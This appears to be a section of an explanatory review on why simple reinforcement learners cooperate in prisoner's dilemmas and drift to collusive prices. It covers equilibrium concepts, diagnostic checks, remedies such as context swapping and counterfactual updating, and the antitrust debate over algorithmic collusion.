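Bell and colleagues prove that if a learner's exploration fades out and its estimates become accurate, any policy it converges to is strongly ratifiable. Otherwise another action would eventually have a higher estimated reward, and the learner would move away from the policy. To estimate both actions accurately, the learner normally has to keep trying both, however rarely. If it stops trying one of them, the theorem guarantees only weak ratifiability, and the learner could cooperate forever.

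The best policy in Newcomb's problem, taking one box, is not strongly ratifiable, so a learner of this kind cannot converge to it. Philosophers disagree about whether a rational choice has to be ratifiable, so the theorem does not settle whether cooperation is a mistake. It does imply that lasting cooperation cannot consist of a fixed policy.

Some learners keep switching because they cannot adopt any ratifiable policy. In the Death in Damascus problem, an agent chooses between two cities, and Death goes to the one where it expects the agent. The only ratifiable policy is to choose each city half the time, which an ε-greedy learner cannot do because it always favours one city. In the own-past game, a learner could settle on defection, but the cooperating learners keep switching anyway.

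Bell and colleagues also prove theorems about learners that never settle, and these fit the cooperating runs better. They apply when exploration fades and the share of rounds in which a learner takes each action converges. Any two actions that both keep a positive share must then earn the same reward when played all the time. C earns 0 when played all the time and D earns −1/2, so only one of them can keep a positive share, and the share of C must approach either 0 or 1.

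Another theorem gives conditions under which an action's share of rounds falls to zero even though the learner keeps trying it. This can happen to D, because always playing D earns less than always playing C. The learner can therefore cooperate in nearly all rounds without its policy ever converging.

This agrees with the ceiling of 1 − ε on the cooperation rate, which approaches 1 as exploration fades. Krueger and colleagues kept ε at 0.1, and their learners still defected in about 14% of rounds. The theorems also assume that the environment responds to the current policy, but in the own-past game its response lags by one round. They give only necessary conditions, so lasting cooperation is consistent with them, but they don't prove that any learner achieves it.

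### Equilibrium with a wrong model

Ratifiability assumes that the agent's estimates are correct for the policy it is following. Economists have developed other equilibrium concepts for agents whose model of the world is wrong. Such an agent's beliefs can depend on its usual behavior, so even a single agent's choice becomes an equilibrium problem.

Spiegler (2014), in *Bayesian Networks and Boundedly Rational Expectations*, gives the example of a patient deciding whether to take a medicine with side effects. The medicine and good health both raise the level of a chemical in the blood, but the medicine has no effect on health. The patient wrongly believes that the chemical causes good health. Over time, the patient sees that health and the chemical level rise and fall together, concludes that stopping the medicine would be harmful, and keeps taking it. The strength of that correlation depends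 on how often the patient takes the medicine. Spiegler calls a pattern of behaviour a "personal equilibrium" if it is optimal given the beliefs it produces.

Esponda and Pouzo (2014), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, define a similar concept for games. Each player considers only certain models of the world possible, and the true one may not be among them. In equilibrium, each player's strategy is optimal given its belief, and the belief is the best fit to the data that the players' strategies generate. Esponda and Pouzo (2015), in *Equilibrium in Misspecified Markov Decision Processes*, extend this to a single agent whose actions change the state it will face next. Three conditions must hold:

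1. The strategy is optimal if the agent's belief is true.
2. The belief fits the long-run data as well as any model the agent considers possible.
3. The long-run data are what the strategy actually produces.

One of Esponda and Pouzo's examples is close to the own-past game. A monopolist chooses between a high and a low price. A sale in one period makes a sale in the next more likely, but the monopolist believes that only the present price matters. It therefore overlooks a delayed benefit of the low price, just as the myopic learner overlooks the delayed benefit of C. In the case they plot, the monopolist ends up mixing the two prices. If it always charged the low price, sales would be frequent and the high price would look better, and the reverse would happen if it always charged the high price.

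In the own-past game, suppose the agent believes that its reward depends only on its present action. Its best-fitting belief about each action is then the record of rewards that action has brought, so the beliefs have the same averages as the learner's estimates. Whether the cooperation is a mistake then depends on which strategies we allow.

If the agent ignores the previous move and plays C with probability p in every round, D's average reward is 1/2 higher than C's at every p. Unlike the monopolist, the agent has no mixture at which both actions look equally good. Always defecting is an equilibrium. Always cooperating also meets the basic definition of an equilibrium, because an agent that never plays D can believe anything about D's reward. But it is not what Esponda and Pouzo call a "perfect" equilibrium, one that is robust to experimentation, because a single D would earn 1/2.

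However, their definition also allows a strategy that depends on the previous move, even if the agent believes that the previous move is irrelevant. Let x be the probability of C after a C, and y the probability of C after a D. In the long run, switches from C to D are as common as switches from D to C. The share of Cs that follow a C is therefore x, the share of Ds that follow a C is y, and

Δ = x − y

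If x − y = 1/2, both actions have the same average reward. The agent is indifferent, so every strategy is optimal given its belief, including this one. In the cooperating runs, x is about 0.93 and y about 0.43. Their settled cooperation therefore qualifies as an equilibrium, and it is robust to experimentation because the agent already tries both actions after either move. (Esponda and Pouzo do not discuss this game. The calculation applies their definition to it.)

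It qualifies only as a description of long-run frequencies. In any given round the learner strictly prefers one action, and the frequencies 0.93 and 0.43 come from its switching between phases. Esponda and Pouzo showed that if behaviour converges, it must converge to an equilibrium of this kind. Their result does not explain how the learner reached these frequencies, because the learner's greedy action never converges.

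By this concept the agent's belief is still wrong, because the agent values two actions equally when their rewards differ by 1/2. But a myopic agent with the correct model would always defect and earn −1/2 per round, while an agent in a cooperative equilibrium earns p/2 − 1/2, where p is now its long-run cooperation rate. So the agent with the wrong model earns more whenever p is positive.

The concept does not predict a particular cooperation rate. It allows any y between 0 and 1/2, with x = y + 1/2, and the agent then cooperates in a share 2y of all rounds, which can be anything from 0 to 1. The ceiling of 90% comes from the exploration rule, and the observed rate of 86% depends on how the estimates move near the boundary.

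## Testing the explanation and changing the outcome

When two learners cooperate, the outcome alone does not show whether they are reciprocating or their averages are confounded. Dou (2025) describes both possibilities among trading algorithms. In some markets the algorithms learn a price-trigger strategy, which reacts when an asset's price strays far from the level expected under collusion. Where noise trading is too risky or prices are too efficient, no such strategy can be an equilibrium, but the algorithms still collude because of a self-confirming bias in what they learn.

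### Five checks

| Check | Result if confounding sustains the cooperation | Result if reciprocity does |
|---|---|---|
| Compare Δ with c/b | Δ is about c/b or higher | Δ can be high or low |
| Compare the averages within phases | D is ahead by c | C stays ahead once later rewards count |
| Force defections at random times | The partner reacts slowly, and not at all if its learning is off | The partner reacts in the next round, even if its learning is off |
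| Replace the partner with a frozen copy | The learner starts to defect | The learner keeps cooperating |
| Raise ε above 1 − √(c/b) | C stops being the greedy action | Depends on the rule the players follow |

The first check needs a record of both sides' moves. In a donation game without noise, the learner's own log is enough, because the other player's hidden moves can be worked out from the learner's rewards. The count should cover every round that went into the learner's averages, with the same weights. Douglas and colleagues point out that simple monitoring is difficult because of the role of early defection. When exploration fades, a log that begins once both players cooperate leaves out the rounds that decided the outcome.

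If Δ is clearly below c/b, C has the lower average and confounding cannot explain the cooperation. A high Δ is less informative. For example, two Pavlov players both aim to cooperate after their moves match and to defect after they differ. With ε = 0.1, their moves match 90.5% of the time, which gives a Δ of 0.59. A patient learner that cooperates with tit-for-tat whenever it isn't exploring has a Δ of 0.

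The second check sorts the rounds by which action was greedy at the time. If the log omits the estimates, one can recover them by replaying the updates on the recorded rewards. In the own-past game, the first round of each phase should be left out because the action before it belongs to the previous phase. There is still little data, since in a 3,000-round run with 86% cooperation, about 300 rounds fall in D phases, and the learner plays C in only about 15 of those.

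A log that marks the exploratory rounds allows a better comparison of C and D. A run of this kind has about 150 exploratory rounds for each action, with expected rewards of −0.14 for C and 0.36 for D. The standard error of the difference is about 0.04, so D's advantage of 0.5 would be clear.

Reciprocating players also gain c in the round when they defect, so the comparison for them must include later rewards. In the earlier Pavlov example, continued cooperation earns more than a single defection once later rewards are counted.

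The third check is to replace the learner's choice with D in randomly chosen rounds. The learner's averages should exclude these rounds, or the forced moves will act as extra exploration. A Pavlov partner defects in the next round unless it happens to explore. A memoryless partner can react only through its estimates. In the cycle traced earlier, Bob's estimate for C was 0.11 above his estimate for D, and one unreturned C lowered his estimate for C by 0.085, so he would still cooperate after a single forced defection. With a step size one-tenth as large, he would switch only after about fourteen forced defections in a row. With learning turned off, he would never switch, but a Pavlov player would still respond.

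This test can mislead when the environment itself responds to a defection. In the own-past game, a forced D makes the next hidden move D with certainty, exactly as tit-for-tat would. The slow automaton in *Q-learning with biased policy rules* (Compte, 2023), a version of *Learned Collusion*, also responds to defection. In both games, an observer would see punishment follow defection, but this doesn't establish that the learner cooperates to avoid punishment, because a learner can cooperate for other reasons.

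In the own-past game, a better test is to leave the response in place and show the learner its previous action. This removes the confounding but keeps the later benefit, so the learner will keep cooperating only if it gives enough weight to the next round.

For the fourth check, the most useful fixed partner is a copy of the old one with its learning switched off. *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* notes that Q-learning converges to the best response when the opponents' strategies are fixed. A memoryless partner frozen in a C phase cooperates 95% of the time whatever the learner does, so the learner learns that D is better. A frozen Pavlov partner still punishes defection, so a patient learner that remembers the last round does best by continuing to cooperate. The check also helps identify pairs of lose-shift players, because a learner facing a frozen one can discover how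 to exploit it.

Raising the exploration rate ε past the threshold should end any cooperation that depends on confounding. The test has to track the greedy action, because many Cs are random when ε is high. With two learners, the value of ε at which cooperation breaks down is more informative than the breakdown itself, because exploration also undermines Pavlov, and does so at a lower ε. With g = 1.8 and γ = 0.6, Pavlov stops being stable at an ε of about 0.51, while the threshold for confounding is 0.67. If C were still the greedy action at ε = 0.6, Pavlov could not be the reason.

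### Rotating learners through copies of the game

Several changes to the learner or its surroundings produce defection. Krueger and colleagues propose one called context swapping, which runs N learners in N copies of the environment and moves each learner to another copy in a fixed order after every round. When a learner cooperates, the benefit goes to the next learner to arrive in that copy. The hidden move each learner faces is now the last action of the learner that was there before it.

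With swapping, every Q-learning run in the own-past game ended in defection. Swapping was slightly less reliable with population-based training. It gives the benefit of a C to a competitor, which lowers the cooperator's relative reward and makes the training procedure less likely to copy the cooperator. But with ten learners and copying after every round, cooperation still occurred up to 20% of the time.

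Krueger and colleagues also tested swapping on a simulated news recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. Showing a user an article makes that type of user more interested in the topic, and more or less likely to return depending on how much the article interests them. Population-based training made the recommenders accurate sooner, but it also changed the users faster and shifted their interests further. Swapping did not noticeably reduce these changes, and it slowed learning in recommenders trained without the population method. Krueger and colleagues consider swapping unsuitable for this environment. The copies of the environment start with the same users, but those users change differently in each copy, so the best recommendations for one copy may be wrong for the next.

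The method assumes that the copies do not influence each other, but even then it fails if the learners always choose the same action as one another. This happens when all N learners have the same starting estimates and the same random draws, and all the copies start in the same state. The previous occupant's last action is then also the learner's own last action, so swapping changes nothing. Identical UCB learners would have the same problem even without shared random draws, because they never randomise.

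Partial agreement can be enough. Suppose each learner spends half its time in long C phases and half in long D phases, and let ρ be the correlation between a learner's phase and that of the learner it follows. The earlier calculation then gives

Δ = (1 − ε)²ρ

With ε = 0.1 and c/b = 1/2, C looks better if the correlation ρ is above 0.62. With c/b = 1/9, as in the investment game at g = 1.8, a correlation of 0.14 is enough.

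Swapping may even help the learners synchronize, since it makes each one's reward depend on another learner's moves. With two copies, each learner's hidden move is the other's last action, which is close to the game between Alice and Bob. Spontaneous coupling could then restore cooperation, especially if c/b is low and the starting estimates are high. The Q-learning runs of Krueger and colleagues had c/b = 1/2, so their success is weak evidence about such cases. Using learners with different starting estimates or different algorithms should reduce the risk.

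### Updating both estimates in every round

Another remedy is counterfactual updating. After each round, the learner updates the estimate for the action it took as usual. It also updates the other estimate, using the reward that the other action would have earned against the same hidden move. In a donation game this is easy to calculate:

- if the learner played C and received r, D would have earned r + c
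- if it played D and received r, C would have earned r − c

Every round now adds a comparison in which D is better by c, so it no longer matters which phase the learner was in. If the two estimates start out equal, D's lead after n rounds with a constant step size is

c × [1 − (1 − α)^n]

With c = 1/2 and α = 0.05, the lead is 0.025 after one round and about 0.26 after fourteen. A discount factor does not affect the lead.

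Banchio and Mantegazza prove that if every player has a dominant action and a learner updates all its estimates at the same speed, the estimate for its dominant action eventually becomes the highest and stays highest. This holds for any number of opponents, whatever algorithms they use. If dominance is only weak, meaning that another action sometimes does equally well, every combination of the opponents' moves must also keep some minimum probability. The theorem, like the paper's results on cooperation, applies to the small-step approximation.

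A second theorem covers games without a dominant action, such as competition over many prices. If all players are ε-greedy, rarely explore and update at the same speed, they learn to play only actions that survive repeated elimination of dominated actions.

The paper illustrates the difference with two firms that have no costs and choose between prices of 0.5 and 2. Customers buy from the cheaper firm, or half from each if the prices are equal, and total demand is 3 minus the lower price. Each firm earns 1 if both charge 2 and 0.625 if both charge 0.5. If one firm undercuts the other, it earns 1.25 and the other earns nothing. Learners that update only their estimate for the price they charged can end up at either price, depending on their starting estimates. Learners that update both estimates always end up at 0.5. This agrees with earlier simulations by John Asker, Chaim Fershtman and Ariel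 Pakes, in which firms chose among 100 prices and had a unit cost of 2. With equal speeds, the second theorem rules out all but the two lowest prices above cost, about 2.03 and 2.13.

How much information this takes depends on the game. In a donation game, the learner needs to know only c, its own cost of cooperating. In other prisoner's dilemmas, the gain from switching depends on the other side's move, so the learner must know the payoffs and either see that move or infer it from its reward. A seller needs to know its rival's price and have a good enough model of demand to work out how much it would have sold at other prices.

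The organiser of a market can supply some of this information. After its display advertising auctions, Google tells bidders the minimum bid that would have won. Banchio and Mantegazza show that sufficient feedback exists for any auction or similar procedure in which honest reporting is a dominant strategy. The least revealing version gives each participant a menu of the outcomes they could have had and the price of each. In a search auction with two advertising slots, a losing bidder needs to know only the two winning bids. Publishing every bid would also work, but Banchio and Mantegazza warn that it could make collusion easier.

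A learner that sees only its own rewards can equalise the speeds at which its two estimates change by using a different step size for each action. With ε = 0.1 it takes the greedy action nineteen times as often as the other, so step sizes of 0.002 for the greedy action and 0.038 for the other would work. But it then learns slowly about the greedy action, and its estimate for the other action reacts strongly to single rewards.

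Equal speeds are sufficient for competition but not necessary. *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude* (Nisan and Zerah, 2026) defines a broad class of learners that almost never play an action if another action would have done better in nearly every past round. The class includes Exp3, which learns only from its own rewards. When such learners play each other, they almost stop playing the actions that repeated elimination of dominated strategies would remove. In a standard model of price competition, their prices end up within two grid steps of the competitive price.

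Low external regret, a more familiar guarantee, means that a learner does nearly as well as the best single action would have done against the same opposing moves. This guarantee is not enough, because Nisan and Zerah construct learners that have it and still reach arbitrarily high prices together.

A learner with memory can still belong to Nisan and Zerah's class, provided it runs a separate copy of a suitable algorithm for each of finitely many remembered situations. A learner that gives weight to the future falls outside the class, because it may accept a lower reward now for higher ones later. Nisan and Zerah regard this as the main limitation of their result. In the own-past game, a domination-avoiding learner therefore defects, although constant cooperation would earn more.

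### A built-in bias towards cooperation

Where cooperation benefits everyone affected, a designer may want to encourage it. Compte studies memoryless Q-learners that cooperate whenever

Q(C) + h > Q(D)

where h is a fixed bias. The estimates follow the usual updates, and only the choice between the actions changes. Without a bias, two learners can fall into a Q-trap after a long disorganised phase, much as a single learner does against the slow automaton. A small bias brings both of them back to C sooner.

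Compte's main example has payoffs of 2.5, 2, 1 and −0.5 for T, R, P and S, with a step size of 0.5 and ε = 0.1. The learners start with D slightly ahead and play 10,000 rounds, and Compte averages over 90 runs. Both learners cooperate in 16% of rounds without a bias and in 74% when each has a bias of 0.04.

This does not explain why a self-interested player would accept a bias. Compte therefore lets each player choose its own bias and looks for equilibria. These are pairs of biases at which neither player could earn more by changing its bias alone. The table shows a player's average reward.

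| Own bias | Partner's bias 0 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.16 | 1.41 | 1.56 | 1.66 | 1.89 |
| 0.02 | 1.38 | 1.61 | 1.71 | 1.77 | 1.84 |
| 0.04 | 1.45 | 1.63 | 1.74 | 1.80 | 1.87 |
| 0.06 | 1.40 | 1.57 | 1.69 | 1.81 | 1.88 |
| 0.08 | 0.50 | 1.19 | 1.49 | 1.69 | 1.87 |

Two unbiased players are not in equilibrium, because either could raise its reward from 1.16 to 1.45 by adopting a bias of 0.04. A bias of 0.04 is the best reply to a partner with the same bias, and so is a bias of 0.06. But the best reply to a partner with a bias of 0.08 is to have no bias. The unbiased player then mostly defects and earns 1.89, while its lenient partner is the only one to cooperate in half of all rounds and earns 0.50.

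These are equilibria only among the short list of biases the players can choose from. A bias also benefits a player only if there are traps and the player can help both sides get out of them. When Compte lowered the step size to 0.1, unbiased learners that started in joint defection did not escape within 100,000 rounds, and a player gained nothing by adopting a bias alone. It was then an equilibrium for both players to have no bias, and also for both to have a bias of 0.06. With the original step size and S raised from −0.5 to 0.5, traps were shallower, unbiased learners earned 1.83 over 100,000 rounds, and having no bias was the only equilibrium.

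Random payoffs make a bias more useful. If each player's rewards vary independently, the players rarely find C attractive at the same time. In one such game, with S = 0, unbiased learners both cooperated in 8% of rounds and earned 1.12. The equilibrium biases, from 0.04 to 0.08, raised earnings to between 1.56 and 1.88.

The same method can raise prices. In a market with seven possible prices from 1.4 to 2.0, each seller earns 1.97 at the competitive price of 1.4 and 3.53 at 1.9, the price that maximises joint profit. Two unbiased Q-learners both charged 1.4 about 60% of the time and earned around 2.25. When each seller's bias towards higher prices was the best reply to the other's, they earned about 3. Compte suggests that firms could find such a bias by testing versions of their software against each other, and that outsiders might have trouble detecting it.

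### High prices without threats or communication

These sellers do not communicate, and neither looks at the other's prices, so they would not be covered by the ban that economists Zach Brown and Alexander MacKay recommend on pricing algorithms that condition on competitors' prices. The ban is aimed at reciprocity, which appeared in simulations by Emilio Calvano and colleagues. Q-learners that remembered the last round's prices learned to reward and punish each other. According to Nisan and Zerah, their profits were typically about 70% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level.

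Douglas and colleagues argue that the ban would not be enough, since their learners reach high prices using only their own actions and profits. A rule against algorithms that punish price cuts would miss them for the same reason. The ban could also block counterfactual updating, a possible remedy. A seller normally needs its rival's price to calculate what its other prices would have earned, so the ban would rule out this remedy if it applied to updating estimates as well as choosing prices. A regulator could avoid this by allowing sellers to use rivals' past prices for that calculation only.

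Existing law may not cover these cases either. Douglas and colleagues write that United States antitrust law often requires some evidence of intentional coordination. Courts may look for "plus factors", such as regular communication or conduct against a firm's own interest, but Douglas and colleagues say their model lacks many of these. Sadoune, Joanis and Lodi (2025) likewise write in *Algorithmic Collusion and the Minimum Price Markov Game* that accidental algorithmic collusion would not trigger antitrust laws.

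Conduct against self-interest is harder to dismiss than the other factors, because a learner that keeps charging the high price in a prisoner's dilemma is playing a dominated action. Nisan and Zerah call this a clear sign of either irresponsibly poor optimisation or long-term cooperation. The first description is accurate for confounded learners, but a court that saw only the prices might infer long-term cooperation.

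Economists disagree about whether to call the result collusion. Banchio and Mantegazza argue that spontaneous coupling is a form of collusion, because its outcomes are indistinguishable from those of firms that monitor each other imperfectly and punish price cuts. Later in the paper, they call it a mechanism that can support collusion but is not itself collusive. Douglas and colleagues call the outcomes "seemingly collusive". Calvano and colleagues look at strategies instead of prices, since badly designed algorithms could also set high prices by mistake.

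In *Learning to Charge More*, Chica, Guo and Lerman (2025) apply a stricter test to learners that remember the last round's prices. They ask whether the learned behaviour is a subgame perfect equilibrium, meaning that no firm could gain by deviating, whatever has happened in earlier rounds. Grim-trigger strategies can pass, but what they call naive collusion passes only if the high price is already an equilibrium of the one-round game. High prices can last even when the behaviour fails this test. They also give conditions on the learned estimates under which firms never leave high prices once experimentation has ended.

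Others doubt that the problem is serious. Cento Veljanovski, cited by Douglas and colleagues, argues that algorithmic collusion is not a legitimate antitrust concern and that existing EU law could adapt to any cases that arise. Sadoune and colleagues find that auctions in which the lowest bid wins, the usual form of public procurement, are generally resistant to unplanned coordination, though not immune.

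Buyers pay the same high price whether reciprocity or confounding causes it, but the effective remedy differs. A ban on conditioning can stop sellers from responding to each other's price cuts, while confounded learners need a different updating or exploration rule. A regulator may not be able to tell the two cases apart from prices alone, as Banchio and Mantegazza say, but with access to the software it could run the frozen-partner check. Lawsuits over pricing software shared by competing firms also raise the question of what the supplier intended. Douglas and colleagues point out that high prices do not prove that the supplier intended them, since identical learners can reach them even if nobody designed the software to do so.
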